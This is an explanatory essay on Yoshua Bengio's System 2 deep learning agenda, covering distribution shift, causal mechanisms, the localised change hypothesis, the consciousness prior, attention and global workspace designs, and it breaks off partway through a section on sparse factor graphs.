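# Bengio's System 2 deep learning agenda and reasoning under changing distributions

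## Fast and slow thinking, and learning from data that keep changing

System 2 deep learning is an artificial intelligence research agenda that Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a pioneer of deep learning, began setting out with collaborators in 2017. Its premise is that neural networks have become good at fast, intuitive thinking but still lack slow, deliberate thinking, and that this lack is most apparent when the world no longer resembles the data a network learned from. The agenda takes its vocabulary from psychology and much of its proposed solution to this statistical problem from the theory of cause and effect.

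### System 1 and System 2

In *Of 2 Minds*, an excerpt from his 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman distinguishes two ways people process information. System 1 works quickly and automatically, with little effort and no sense of voluntary control. An experienced driver on an empty road relies on it and can chat with a passenger at the same time. System 2 handles mental work that demands attention and proceeds in ordered steps, such as multiplying 17 by 24. Most people see at once that the answer can't be 123, but to get 408 they have to recall the method from school, hold partial results in memory and keep track of where they are. Effortful tasks compete for the same limited attention, so people shouldn't try this multiplication while turning left into dense traffic.

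Kahneman took the labels "System 1" and "System 2" from the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West. He uses a sentence like "System 2 calculates products" as shorthand for facts about effort and attention, not as an explanation of how anyone multiplies. Some critics doubt that thinking divides in two at all.

Kahneman also says that slow thinking takes over when fast thinking offers no answer, or when an event violates a person's model of the world, such as a lamp jumping or a cat barking. With practice, some tasks that once needed slow thinking can be done with fast thinking. A chess master, for example, finds strong moves automatically. In *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, the fullest statement of the agenda, Goyal and Bengio (2020) estimate that a fast response can take as little as a tenth of a second, while a deliberate one typically takes seconds.

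### How a network learns, and what its test score means

A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. To train one to tell cats from dogs, engineers feed it labelled photographs, and an algorithm shifts the weights slightly after each mistake to reduce the error. The engineers don't program in what to look for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how the early layers of an image network may come to detect edges and simple shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces or objects.

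The same procedure works on text. A language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues, and it writes by repeatedly making such predictions. A chain of thought is the reasoning steps that a language model writes before its answer.

With enough training, a large network may label every training photograph correctly. This proves little about how it will label new ones, since such a network can fit even random labels. The *Generalization* chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* compares this to a student who has memorised the answers to past exams and may be unable to answer a new question. Engineers therefore keep some photographs out of training and count the network's mistakes on those. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the "one simple trick" on which machine learning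 depends.

Why the trick works takes a little notation. Call $P$ the distribution of the data, meaning the probabilities with which the source produces each possible pair of a photograph $x$ and a label $y$. Let $f$ be the trained network and $l$ a measure of how bad a prediction is. The quantity anyone cares about is the average loss over everything the source could produce:

$$R = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\,l(f(x),y)\,\big]$$

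We can't compute $R$ because we don't know $P$, but we can estimate $R$ from the average loss on the held-out examples, just as pollsters estimate the views of an electorate from a sample. If a network mislabels 5% of 10,000 held-out photographs, its true error rate is very probably within half a percentage point of 5%. The training photographs can't be used for this estimate because the network's weights already depend on them.

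A trustworthy test score depends on the i.i.d. assumption (for "independent and identically distributed"): all examples, in training and in testing, come independently from one fixed distribution. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021), which Goyal and Bengio co-wrote, points out that some learning algorithms also provably approach the lowest achievable error as i.i.d. data accumulate. The paper lists four conditions behind deep learning's successes: massive data, large models, fast computers and i.i.d. problems. It says that people often ignore the last of these, and that researchers partly create it themselves. Image benchmarks, for example, take their training and test pictures from the same collection, and some game-playing programs store their experiences and later learn from them in shuffled order.

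### When the distribution changes

Suppose the photographs now come from a different distribution, $Q$. The test score is still a good estimate of the error under $P$, but it carries no information about the error under $Q$. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives an extreme case in which the animals in the pictures look exactly as before, but from tomorrow everything people called a cat counts as a dog and vice versa. No algorithm could detect this change from the pictures, let alone correct for it. Anyone who drops the i.i.d. assumption therefore has to replace it with an assumption about how the new distribution relates to the old.

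Ordinary cases are milder but can be just as harmful. The textbook describes a startup that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. Blood from healthy older men was hard to get, so the company collected it from university students instead. A classifier would have separated the patients from the students almost perfectly, using age, hormone levels, diet and other differences unrelated to the disease. It would also have scored well on a held-out test set from the same collection.

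A data source is non-stationary when its distribution changes over time. Spam is non-stationary because spammers write new kinds of message once a filter catches the old ones. Sometimes using a model causes the change. In the textbook's example, a lender finds that borrowers in Oxford shoes tend to repay and borrowers in sneakers tend to default, so it starts granting loans by footwear. Soon every applicant wears Oxfords without being any more creditworthy. A robot, or anything else that acts as well as observes, normally faces changing data because its own actions and those of others keep altering what it sees next.

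Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation means performing well on data from a distribution other than the training one. In the zero-shot case, the learner gets no examples from the new distribution. In the $k$-shot case, it gets $k$ examples, where $k$ is usually small. Goyal and Bengio treat both cases as one question of how many new examples a learner needs before it performs well again.

Systematic generalisation is a more specific ability, which linguists studied first. It means understanding new combinations of known parts, including combinations the training distribution could never produce. For example, a collection of pictures might contain only red cubes but both red and blue balls. A person who has seen it knows what "blue" means and what a cube is, and will recognise a blue cube. A network could get every blue cube wrong and still have a perfect score, even on an infinite test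 set from $P$, because blue cubes have probability zero under $P$ and so contribute nothing to $R$. More data from the same source would not help. A standard statistical correction, which gives more weight to training examples that are more common in the new distribution, also fails because the training data contain no blue cubes. Bengio (2019), in the keynote lecture *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning*, gave the example of escaping from a car by smashing the window with a headrest, which people can work out without having seen it done.

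### Inductive bias and the no-free-lunch theorem

A learner needs more than the examples it has seen to predict the ones it hasn't. Suppose a problem has ten possible inputs, each with the answer yes or no, and a learner has seen eight of them with their answers. There are four possible ways to answer the last two, and all of them fit the eight known answers. Whatever the learner guesses, it will get both right in one of the four cases, one right in two of them and neither right in the last. Averaged over the four cases, it gets one of the two right, which is no better than tossing a coin.

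This is the idea behind the no-free-lunch theorem: no learning algorithm is best for every distribution, and one that does better on some must do worse on others. To do better than the coin, a learner needs an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. The bias helps if it matches the world. Image networks get one from convolution, which applies the same small detector at every position in the picture, so a cat in the left corner produces the same response as one in the right. Without convolution, a network would need training examples of cats in both corners.

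As that example suggests, data can often replace bias. Goyal and Bengio accept that inductive biases can be described as "training data in disguise", and concede that even a good bias may help less on very large datasets. They infer that its advantage is more likely to appear when new data are scarce, as they are after a change in distribution. The learner then needs assumptions about what stays the same and what sort of change to expect, as well as a preference that suits one fixed distribution.

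### Causes, mechanisms and interventions

Causal models can express such expectations. They add interventions to ordinary statistics. An intervention is a change to one variable or mechanism in a system, usually made by an agent. Schölkopf and colleagues illustrate the difference by noting that open umbrellas are good evidence of rain, but closing them does not stop the rain.

The agenda's own stock example is altitude and temperature. *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (2014), which collects pairs of measurements whose causal direction is known, includes German weather data from places between sea level and 2,960 metres. Temperature falls by roughly one degree Celsius for every 100 metres of height. Write $A$ for altitude and $T$ for average temperature. Probability theory allows two ways of splitting up their joint distribution:

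$$P(A,T) = P(A)\,P(T\mid A) = P(T)\,P(A\mid T)$$

In the first version, we pick an altitude and then a temperature suited to it, while in the second we pick the temperature first. Both reproduce the weather data exactly, however much there is, so we can't choose between them by how well they fit. Their predictions differ once we treat each as a claim about what causes what and someone intervenes on altitude or temperature.

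| Intervention | Prediction if altitude causes temperature | Prediction if temperature causes altitude | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift the thermometer 500 m by balloon | About 5 degrees colder | No change in temperature | About 5 degrees colder |
| Heat the place by 5 degrees | No change in altitude | The place sinks by several hundred metres | No change in altitude |

$P(T\mid A)$ is a causal mechanism, the rule by which a variable's direct causes determine its value or its probabilities. $P(A\mid T)$ is a valid summary of the data but doesn't correspond to any process in the world. Real data are rarely this clean. Germany's mountains are all in the south, so latitude affects both altitude and temperature. Such a third factor, called a confounder, can create or hide a correlation. Because the south is warmer, latitude should weaken the observed link between altitude and cold, but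 the effect of altitude is evidently strong enough to outweigh it.

The mechanism has a second advantage, which matters more for changing distributions. Suppose, with invented figures, that half the weather stations in one country are high up, and that 90% of the high stations and 20% of the low ones are cold. Then 82% of the cold stations are high. In a flatter country with the same physics, only a tenth of the stations are high. The mechanism's 90% and 20% stay the same, but the share of cold stations that are high drops to 33%, and the overall share of cold stations falls from 55% to 27%. A learner that had stored its knowledge in the causal direction would need to revise only the proportion of high stations, while one that had stored it the other way round would have to revise everything. In Goyal and Bengio's terms, a statistical model captures a single distribution, while a causal model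 captures a family of distributions, one for each possible intervention.

Observation alone, however, often can't determine which of several causal structures is correct, as with the two recipes above. Choosing among them generally takes interventions or further assumptions. The example also gives the learner variables such as altitude, whereas a camera provides only unlabeled pixels. Schölkopf and colleagues call the discovery of suitable high-level variables from raw observations causal representation learning, and consider it a central open problem.

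### The agenda from 2017 to 2022

The first step was a short theoretical paper dated 26 September 2017. *The Consciousness Prior* (Bengio, 2017) proposed a new inductive bias, or prior. A network should keep a large internal state, which Bengio compared to everything a brain represents unconsciously, and at each moment select a few elements of it to form a small "conscious" state, a thought. Bengio's hypothesis was that a few well-chosen elements are enough for a useful prediction. For example, people can easily foresee whether a pile of blocks will fall off a table, even when nobody could predict where each block will land. "Consciousness" here meant only attention to information that a person could report, not felt experience. The paper contained no experiments and recommended starting with toy ones.

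Kahneman's labels do not appear in that text. Bengio named the agenda after them on 11 December 2019, in his keynote in Vancouver at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The abstract of the talk, *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning*, says that past progress mostly involved static datasets and perception. On his slides, Bengio wrote "Current DL" under System 1 and "Future DL" under System 2, and he linked System 2 to the changes in distribution that any agent has to face.

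Goyal and Bengio then worked the lecture's ideas into a long paper, which came out as a preprint in 2020 and in a journal in 2022. They listed six inductive biases they wanted to add to deep learning, including the assumption that changes in distribution come from interventions. They wrote that how to implement these biases efficiently and combine them in a single system was still mostly an open question.

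## Bengio's argument: deliberate reasoning exists to cope with changed situations

Slow reasoning and changing data look like two separate problems. A program could be excellent at long multiplication and useless in an unfamiliar town, or the reverse. Bengio's reasons for tackling them together lie scattered across the 2019 keynote slides and the long paper with Goyal. In order, and in their strongest form, they come to this:

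1. Agents meet non-stationary data because they act, others act, and places and goals change.
2. Without the i.i.d. assumption, a learner has no reason to expect its knowledge to carry over unless it assumes something about how distributions change.
3. People, who cope with change better than machines do, call on conscious attention when a situation is new and return to habit with practice.
4. People can usually explain a change in one sentence, which suggests that changes are local: in the right variables, only one or a few things differ.
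5. A learner that stores its knowledge in those variables therefore has little to relearn.

If this is right, engineers have a reason to build System 2 features into neural networks, even for tasks that don't look like reasoning.

### Why an agent's data keep changing

On his keynote slides, Bengio listed what can change for an agent: its own actions, the actions of others, places, times, sensors, goals and policies (rules for choosing actions). In the spoken version, which survives as an automatic transcript in Coconote's *Exploration of System 2 Recognition in Artificial Intelligence*, he added that a child's body also changes.

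Goyal and Bengio trace these changes to two sources. One is that the mix of situations the agent encounters has not yet stabilised. Someone who wanders through a city at random will eventually have spent a steady share of their time in each street. Before then, each new neighbourhood changes the mix of what they see, even though the city is the same. The time a process needs to approach such steady proportions is its mixing time, which can be longer than the agent's life. Goyal and Bengio mention a person who moves to another country and a player who reaches a new level of a video game. A learner's own progress has the same effect, since a better player sees different parts of the game.

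The other source of change is intervention, such as somebody locking a few doors in a labyrinth. The two sources overlap, because walking somewhere is itself an action. Real learners keep meeting new situations because their time is limited and other agents, who are also learning, keep changing the world. In a world without other agents, a learner that lived forever could in principle build a perfect model, and then nothing would be new to it.

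The argument is hard to dispute for robots, self-driving cars and dialogue systems. Goyal and Bengio acknowledge that it may seem irrelevant to recognising objects in still pictures. They also conclude that a learner that should withstand change may have to train in changing environments, even though this makes learning algorithms harder to compare.

Goyal and Bengio quote a 2019 remark by the machine-learning researcher Léon Bottou: "Nature doesn't shuffle data, and we should not." Researchers often shuffle their data and so destroy evidence of what stays the same between environments and how one environment changes into the next.

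In the example of the two invented countries, a learner that sees the weather stations of one country and then the other can notice that high stations are equally likely to be cold in both, while the share of cold stations that are high falls from 82% to 33%. This is evidence about which description follows the mechanism. If the learner instead sees equal numbers of stations from the two countries, pooled and shuffled, it finds that 66% of the cold stations are high. That figure is true of neither country, and nothing in the pooled data suggests that the share differed between them.

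Keeping the order helps only if the data come from more than one environment and the learner can tell roughly where one ends and the next begins. Bengio thinks this is often possible. According to the Coconote transcript, he told a questioner that data that seem to come from one distribution sometimes come from several related ones, from different places or times, and that researchers pay too little attention to this.

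### What people do at a road block

Goyal and Bengio add a road block to Kahneman's example of a driver chatting with a passenger. The driver now has to look out for new information and think through what to do next, and may ask the passenger to be quiet. In AIhub's *What is AI?* (2022), an interview by the Rutgers brain-imaging researcher Stephen Hanson, Bengio gives the example of a North American who rents a car in London. This driver keeps one rule in mind, to stay on the left, and uses it to override impulses that would otherwise cause an accident.

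Practice can also turn a deliberate skill into a habitual one. Someone learning a foreign language first applies grammar rules slowly and with effort. With practice, the language becomes habitual, and the speaker may eventually forget the rules. If the speaker then encounters a new rule, part of the skill may have to return to slow, conscious processing for a while. People can apply a rule without practice after hearing it only once, though awkwardly at first.

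Goyal and Bengio suggest a computational reason why slow thinking suits new situations. Knowledge of how the world works can help answer almost any question, including new ones, but finding the answer takes a search, and an exhaustive search is usually infeasible. A trained shortcut from question to answer is fast but inflexible. For example, if a street closes, a driver with a map can cross out that street and plan a new route, but a driver who has only memorised the usual route doesn't know a detour.

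The map also helps explain why reasoning belongs in an argument about changing data. Goyal and Bengio point out that locking some doors in a labyrinth can drastically change the best policy. A tiny correction to what the agent knows may therefore require a completely new plan, which the agent has to work out before it has had any chance to practise it. If small changes in the world always called for small changes in behaviour, a fast network with well-organised knowledge might be enough. The need for new plans seems to me the best reason for connecting reasoning with changing data, and it depends on the changes being small.

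### The localised change hypothesis

The localised change hypothesis is the assumption that most changes in distribution, when described in the right variables, come from changing one or a few variables or mechanisms. Bengio's example in the keynote was putting on sunglasses, which changes the data at the retina enormously, although one variable going from 0 to 1 explains the whole change.

One reason to believe the hypothesis is that people can explain many changes in a few words, often a single sentence, which Goyal and Bengio call "a very strong clue". When existing words are inadequate, people coin a new one for a hidden variable that makes the change easy to explain. *From Conscious Processing to System 2 Deep Learning* (Bengio, 2021) gives the linguistic example of dropping a phone. The verb picks out an action and the noun an object, and the action typically changes only one attribute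 of that object directly. The other reason is physical. An action happens at a particular place and time, so it can directly affect only a few things, and all its other effects follow from those.

A local change can require either inference or relearning. Someone who puts on sunglasses already knows how sunglasses affect vision, so the brain only has to infer that they are on. A visitor to London who is used to driving on the right has to learn a new rule, but the laws of physics and most of what other people do are the same as at home.

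The keynote slides argue from locality to fast learning by counting bits of information. Suppose a model has 1,000 variables and mechanisms, any of which may have changed. If exactly one of them did, about 10 bits are enough to say which. If two did, it takes 19 bits, and if any combination is possible, it takes 1,000. The learner also has to find the new values, but there are few of those too. Bengio concludes that a few observations from the new distribution will do. (A related calculation, about how many of a network's parameters have to move, has a more precise form.)

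That conclusion also requires each observation to reveal a fair amount about the change. A local change leaves less to find out, but the evidence can still be hard to get. If the rate of a rare side effect rises from one patient in 1,000 to two, only one number has changed, yet doctors will need thousands of patients to notice.

### Stable and volatile knowledge

Goyal and Bengio want a learner to keep stable knowledge apart from volatile knowledge. Causal mechanisms are mostly stable, and so is the translation from raw perception into concepts. The current values of variables are volatile, as are the few mechanisms that somebody has just altered. One of their contrasts is between $E = mc^2$, which should hold whatever else happens, and the equation

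$$\text{GDP}_t = 1.05\,\text{GDP}_{t-1} + \text{noise}$$

which may describe one country's growth well and then fail when something in the economy changes.

A learner can take its time over the stable part, because the cost is spread over a lifetime, or over many lifetimes if people pass on what they know. It has to learn the volatile part quickly and from few examples, so this part should be as small as possible. Goyal and Bengio therefore call for at least two speeds of learning, as in meta-learning, or learning to learn. In simplified notation, meta-learning looks for

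$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{e}\Big[L_e\big(\mathrm{adapt}(\theta, D_e)\big)\Big]$$

Here $e$ is an environment, $D_e$ is a small set of examples from it, and $L_e$ is the loss in that environment after the learner has adapted to those examples. The fast inner loop adapts the learner, while the slow outer loop adjusts $\theta$, the settings from which every adaptation starts, so that adaptation works well on average. There can be more than two loops, and Goyal and Bengio describe a series that runs from evolution through culture and individual learning to the motor control involved in reaching for a fruit.

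They also want the learner to be pushed to find what stays stable among things that seem to be changing. The driver who comes back from London, for example, could store the side of the road as a variable with two values. In Tokyo, the driver would then only need to notice which value applies, without relearning anything. This works best when the learner can build the new concept from old ones. People can learn such a concept from a single example or definition, but an entirely new skill or kind of object takes longer.

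### From human attention to better machines

None of this shows that copying the structure of human thought will help machines. Goyal and Bengio observe that new situations commonly require conscious attention, and infer that System 2 is "crucial" for the flexibility that the natural world demands. But attention might mainly interrupt habits and gather information, while the solution comes mostly from unconscious knowledge.

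Bengio gives System 1 a large role in the brain. He told Hanson that in a way "it's all system one", apart from a bottleneck through which different parts of the brain exchange a little information. In the paper with Goyal, conscious computation is the tip of the iceberg, and even planning relies on System 1 to come up with candidate solutions. Adding such a bottleneck to a network with poor intuitions might therefore help very little. Similarly, on the last slide of the keynote, Bengio hypothesizes that System 2 needs good System 1 abilities to be efficient.

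The evolutionary part of the argument is weaker than it sounds. In the AIhub interview, Bengio says that evolution would have deleted our genes if we couldn't deal with changes in the world. Goyal and Bengio more cautiously write that people may have evolved this ability "maybe simply because life experience is highly non-stationary". Either way, survival shows that people have some way of coping with change, but it is little evidence of which of their features provide it.

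For example, people can reliably hold only a handful of items in working memory. *Machine learning and information theory concepts towards an AI Mathematician* (2024), a later restatement of the agenda, presents this limit as one of the inductive biases that helped reasoning evolve. But it could instead be a limit of brain tissue, in which case people reason well despite it and a machine would do better without it. Researchers can't distinguish between these explanations by observing people drive around road blocks, but they could do so, at least for networks, by training two networks that differ only in this limit. Goyal and Bengio consider the ability to run such tests an advantage of machine learning.

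In March 2022, Hanson doubted that humans are very good at handling such changes. Bengio replied that they are better than machines, and Hanson agreed, saying machines didn't handle them at all. Humans' lead over the machines of the time is a reason to study people for ideas, but that reason weakens as machines improve, and the lead was never much evidence that the human design is the best one.

A more recent objection is that slow reasoning and learning from interaction need not go together. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (2026) treats fast and slow thinking as two modes of inference, and learning from static data and from interaction as two modes of learning. All four combinations are possible. An agent can learn by acting on reflex, without search or planning, and a system can use slow counterfactual reasoning to learn from a fixed dataset. Bengio could accept this,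 since he claims that slow reasoning helps with change, not that nothing else does. But it means that the case for System 2 in particular has to rest on the human example and the localised change hypothesis, and not just on the fact that agents live in a changing world. Goyal and Bengio also say that larger networks, better optimisation and better handling of uncertainty might help close the gap with humans.

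### Changes that are not local

The hypothesis is about "most" changes, so whether it holds depends on how common counterexamples are. The argument from physics covers only interventions, not changes that occur because an agent's experience hasn't settled down. A person who moves to another country may find that the language, climate, prices, manners and thousands of other variables are different, though nobody has intervened on any of them. Bengio's example of a North American driving in London suits his hypothesis because little that matters to the driver is different there.

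Even local interventions accumulate. A robot that comes out of storage after a month faces the combined effect of everything everyone did in the meantime. Whether a change looks local therefore depends partly on how often the learner observes its environment.

I also think the one-sentence test proves less than Goyal and Bengio suggest. "A pandemic has begun" is a short sentence, but a pandemic changes travel, work, schooling and much else. The sentence can be short because speaker and listener already know what a pandemic involves. Goyal and Bengio partly concede this by adding that a new word makes a change easy to explain only to someone who understands the word and the mechanisms behind it. And if people can coin a word for any change, a short description doesn't show that the change was local. A fair test would fix the variables before the change and then count how many the learner has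 to update.

Bengio conceded to Hanson that a closely related assumption, that each thing depends directly on only a few others, is "often not appropriate" because the world is more complicated than that. His answer was that System 2 handles the aspects of the world that fit the assumption and System 1 handles the rest. The same answer could apply to changes that aren't local, but Bengio says System 1 needs a lot of practice, so the learner would adapt slowly to those changes.

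Bengio (2022), in *GFlowNets and System 2 Deep Learning*, proposes another, weaker replacement for the i.i.d. assumption, under which the test data come from the same causal dynamics as the training data but from a different state. The starting conditions, the interventions or the environment may differ, and the new state may have been very unlikely during training. This covers the person who moves abroad, since the laws of nature and of human behaviour are the same there. But it doesn't say that only a few things differ, and the bit-counting argument for fast learning depends on that. The same slides include local interventions as a separate assumption.

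### When nobody has supplied the variables

So far the learner has had convenient variables such as "sunglasses on" or "side of the road". In raw camera data, putting on sunglasses changes almost every pixel, and Bengio said in the keynote that you can't really find a pixel that is the cause of another pixel. In his 2021 lecture he added that nobody observes the causal variables directly in realistic settings, so the learner also needs an encoder, a network that translates raw data into those variables. The hypothesis is that changes are small in some description, but it doesn't specify which one, so we can't use it to predict how quickly a learner will adapt until that learner has a suitable encoder.

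Bengio uses the hypothesis to search for the description. If good variables make adaptation fast, then fast adaptation is a sign of good variables, and an algorithm can train the encoder to make adaptation fast. Goyal and Bengio add that a good candidate for a variable is something an agent can control without directly influencing most other things. An infant who finds that a push moves the cup but not the table has some reason to treat the cup's position as a variable. Words are also a clue, since people tend to have names for the variables they reason about.

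This is a sensible way to search, but it brings back a version of the original problem. The meta-learning objective is an average over environments, the $\mathbb{E}_e$ in the formula, so a good score predicts performance in further environments from the same source. The method replaces an i.i.d. assumption about examples with a similar assumption about environments. That is progress, because someone who has driven in ten countries is probably better prepared for an eleventh than someone who has made ten thousand trips in one. But variables that made all past changes look small may not do the same for a new kind of change. If the training environments never included such a change, it contributes nothing to the average, just as blue cubes contributed nothing to the test score of a network that had only seen red ones.

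### Is changing data the "key element"?

Commentators tend to link System 2 to changing distributions more closely than Bengio does. AIhub's *IJCAI2021 invited talks round up 2* (2021) presents better OOD generalisation as the purpose of System 2 deep learning. The workshop report *Embodied, Situated, and Grounded Intelligence* (2022) attributes to Bengio the view that System 2 is "primarily responsible" for people's ability to generalise to a wide range of domains. *Towards Conscious Service Robots* (2025) hypothesises that the architecture of the human mind evolved for changing environments and that robots with "key elements" of that architecture will handle OOD data flexibly.

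When Bengio calls something "key" or "core", he is talking about attention, the mechanism that lets a network focus on a few of its inputs at a time. In the keynote he called attention mechanisms "the key to move to the next stage". The abstract on the NeurIPS website describes one version, soft attention, as a "key ingredient", and in the 2021 lecture attention is the "core ingredient" of conscious reasoning. The keynote slides instead list OOD generalisation, the ability to cope with changed distributions, as one of three things missing from deep learning, along with higher-level cognition and the perspective of an agent. Bengio told the audience that progress on one would help with the others, but he didn't rank them.

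*Deep Learning for AI*, the 2021 overview by Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, treats the problems more separately. It lists the need for too much data, poor robustness to changes in distribution, and weakness at System 2 tasks as separate shortcomings. It then describes robustness as a special case of a broader aim, learning new tasks from fewer examples. It connects change with conscious thought only in a later passage, about driving in a city with unusual traffic rules.

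Goyal and Bengio say they focus on out-of-distribution generalisation, and they call System 2 "crucial" to achieving it. Bengio opens both his 2021 and 2022 lectures by saying that current machine learning lacks this ability, and he states on a 2021 slide that humans use System 2 for it. So changing distributions are the main problem that Bengio wants System 2 to solve, and the main test of whether it works. But he doesn't call them the key element of the agenda in any of these texts, and that wording shouldn't be attributed to him.

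Some later researchers still link System 2 to OOD generalisation but don't require the world to change. *Bridging Reasoning to Learning* (2025), which cites Goyal and Bengio, counts a problem as out-of-distribution when its solution is more complex than any in the training data. For a network trained to multiply three-digit numbers, multiplying thirty-digit numbers would be such a problem, even though there has been no intervention and the rules of arithmetic are the same.

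## The structure Bengio and Goyal would build into neural networks

If most changes are small when described in the right variables, a network has to find those variables, pick out the few that matter at the moment, and apply what it has already learned to them. Goyal and Bengio's designs for this start from the 2017 consciousness prior.

### From a large state to a single thought

In Bengio's scheme, an agent receives an observation $s_t$ at each moment $t$, for instance a camera image. A recurrent network, which is one that carries its state forward from moment to moment, turns the observation into a large unconscious state:

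$$h_t = F(s_t, h_{t-1})$$

This $h_t$ is a very long list of numbers that covers everything the agent currently represents. In a kitchen, that might include the position of every cup, the hum of the fridge and the colour of the tiles. A second recurrent network then forms the small conscious state:

$$c_t = C(h_t, c_{t-1}, z_t)$$

$C$ uses attention to select a handful of elements from $h_t$, for example that a glass is at the edge of the table and a cat is walking towards it. The previous thought, $c_{t-1}$, is an input because it affects what is worth attending to next. The last input, $z_t$, is random noise, which allows the same situation to lead to different thoughts. This is useful when an agent is exploring several interpretations or plans.

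A thought should be useful, for instance for predicting what happens next. Bengio therefore adds a verifier network, $V(h_t, c_{t-k})$, which compares a thought from $k$ steps ago with the present unconscious state and outputs a number for how well they agree. If the earlier thought was that the glass would end up on the floor, $V$ should be high once $h_t$ includes broken glass. Training for good predictions also changes $F$, the network that produces the large state. A few pixels aren't enough to make a prediction about the glass, so $F$ has to learn to describe the kitchen in terms of things like glasses and cats. The scheme acts as a prior because it favors representations of this kind.

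Bengio pointed out, however, that attention can't be trained only to make good predictions, because the network would then attend to whatever is trivially predictable, such as a wall staying in place. He left open what the objective should be. He suggested that the agent's reward could ultimately serve, perhaps with some pressure to attend to varied things, but had no experiments to test this. Three years later, *Deep Learning and the Global Workspace Theory* (2020), a proposal for linking separate networks, still listed how attention learns to select relevant information as an open question, with candidate objectives ranging from self-prediction to survival.

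The 2017 text is more about single thoughts than chains of them. Bengio made the connection to slow thinking explicit in a 2019 revision. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) quotes the revision's statement that typical System 2 tasks "require a sequence of conscious steps".

### How attention picks an argument for a function

The selecting is done by a mechanism that Bengio helped to introduce in 2014 for machine translation. To choose the next French word, a translator usually needs only a few words of the English sentence, and which ones they are changes from word to word. Goyal and Bengio give the standard formula:

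$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Each available object has a key, a list of $d$ numbers that describes it, and a value, the content it can pass on. ($V$ here is the table of values, not the verifier.) The part of the network that needs an input has a query, a list of $d$ numbers that describes what it needs. Multiplying the query and a key entry by entry, adding up the products and dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ gives a score for how well they match. The softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives positive weights that add up to one. The output is the weighted average of the values.

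Suppose a scene contains two balls and a wall, and the four numbers in each key stand for "ball", "wall", "moving" and "red". The query $(2, 0, 2, 0)$ describes a moving ball of any colour. Since $d = 4$, we divide each dot product by $\sqrt{d} = 2$.

| Object | Key | Score | Weight | Value (speed in m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling red ball | (1, 0, 1, 1) | 2 | 0.67 | 3 |
| Resting blue ball | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.24 | 0 |
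| Red wall | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0.09 | 0 |

The output is $0.67 \times 3$, or about 2 metres per second, which is too low because a third of the weight went to things that aren't moving. If training makes the query five times larger, the scores become 10, 5 and 0, the rolling ball gets more than 99% of the weight, and the output rises to 2.98 metres per second. In real networks, training determines all these numbers, and they rarely have such clear meanings.

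If the red ball stops and the blue one starts rolling, their keys change, and the same query picks out the blue ball. A function that predicts how far the moving ball will travel in the next half-second doesn't need to change, because its input is whichever object matches the query. In a network without attention, each unit always receives its input from the same units, so a rule learned for one place may be useless when the relevant object appears in another. Variable binding is the computer science term for the link between a function's open slot and a particular object. A rule for collisions needs two slots, which a network can fill using two queries, one for each ball.

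If the receiver gets only a value, such as a speed, it has no record of which object the value describes. Goyal and Bengio therefore suggest sending the key along with the value, as a kind of name. Later computations can use the name to refer back to the object, as a program does with a pointer.

Goyal and Bengio consider soft attention only part of what System 2 needs. Soft attention mixes its inputs, whereas people see only one interpretation of an ambiguous drawing at a time. Mixing makes training easier because a small change in a weight produces a small change in the error, which the learning algorithm can use to adjust the weight. But Goyal and Bengio also want sharp choices, discrete types, and a way to reason about which functions and objects belong together, since a good match between key and query doesn't guarantee that a step is worth taking.

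### A narrow channel that everyone can read

Attention determines what a function receives. To describe how a network's many specialised parts should exchange information, Goyal and Bengio borrow from global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars put forward in the 1980s. Baars compared the mind to a theatre. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) explains that, in this metaphor, specialised unconscious processes work in parallel in the dark and compete for access to a small lit stage. Whatever reaches the stage becomes available to the whole audience.

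A network built along these lines has modules, each with its own parameters, and a small shared memory called the workspace. In an example from *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, 2026), one module stores who is holding each object, and another stores where each person is. Neither can answer "Where is the football?" on its own. The first has to put the holder's name, "Jeff", into the workspace before the second can look up Jeff and return "the room".

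This question would take two steps through a channel of any width, because the second lookup needs the result of the first. But if a network had to find the football, the apple and the milk, a wide channel would let it look for all three at once, while a workspace with room for one or two items would make it deal with them in turn. Goyal and Bengio use this limit to explain why System 2 is slow and sequential while the modules themselves run in parallel. *A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024) adds that limited capacity also makes selective attention necessary.

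The other expected benefit is a common code. If one module detects a fire by smell and another by sight, the module that plans an escape should be able to use either message. If ten modules each communicated privately with the other nine, they could need 90 translations, one for each sender and receiver. With a shared code, they need 20, one into the code and one out of it for each module. A newly added smoke alarm would only have to learn the code, and the escape module could use its message without further training. Goyal and Bengio hypothesise that this interchangeability improves systematic generalisation, because modules that have never been used together can still combine their information.

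Bengio and Goyal recommend combining the global workspace with local connections that bypass it, because neighbouring parts of the brain appear to communicate directly and the fixed route from pixels to objects has worked well in image networks.

### The ball, the hand and the pixels

A channel that carries only a few items is a good design only if a few items usually suffice. Goyal and Bengio therefore make an assumption about the world itself, at least about the part of it that people put into words. Let $v_1, \dots, v_n$ be high-level variables such as "the hand is open" or "the ball is on the ground". A factor graph writes their joint distribution as a product:

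$$P(v_1,\dots,v_n) = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_j f_j(v_{S_j})$$

Each factor $f_j$ expresses how the variables in one group, $S_j$, depend on each other, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The graph is sparse if every group is small and there aren't too many groups. An unrestricted distribution over 20 yes-or-no variables takes more than a million numbers to write down, while one built from 30 three-variable factors takes 240.

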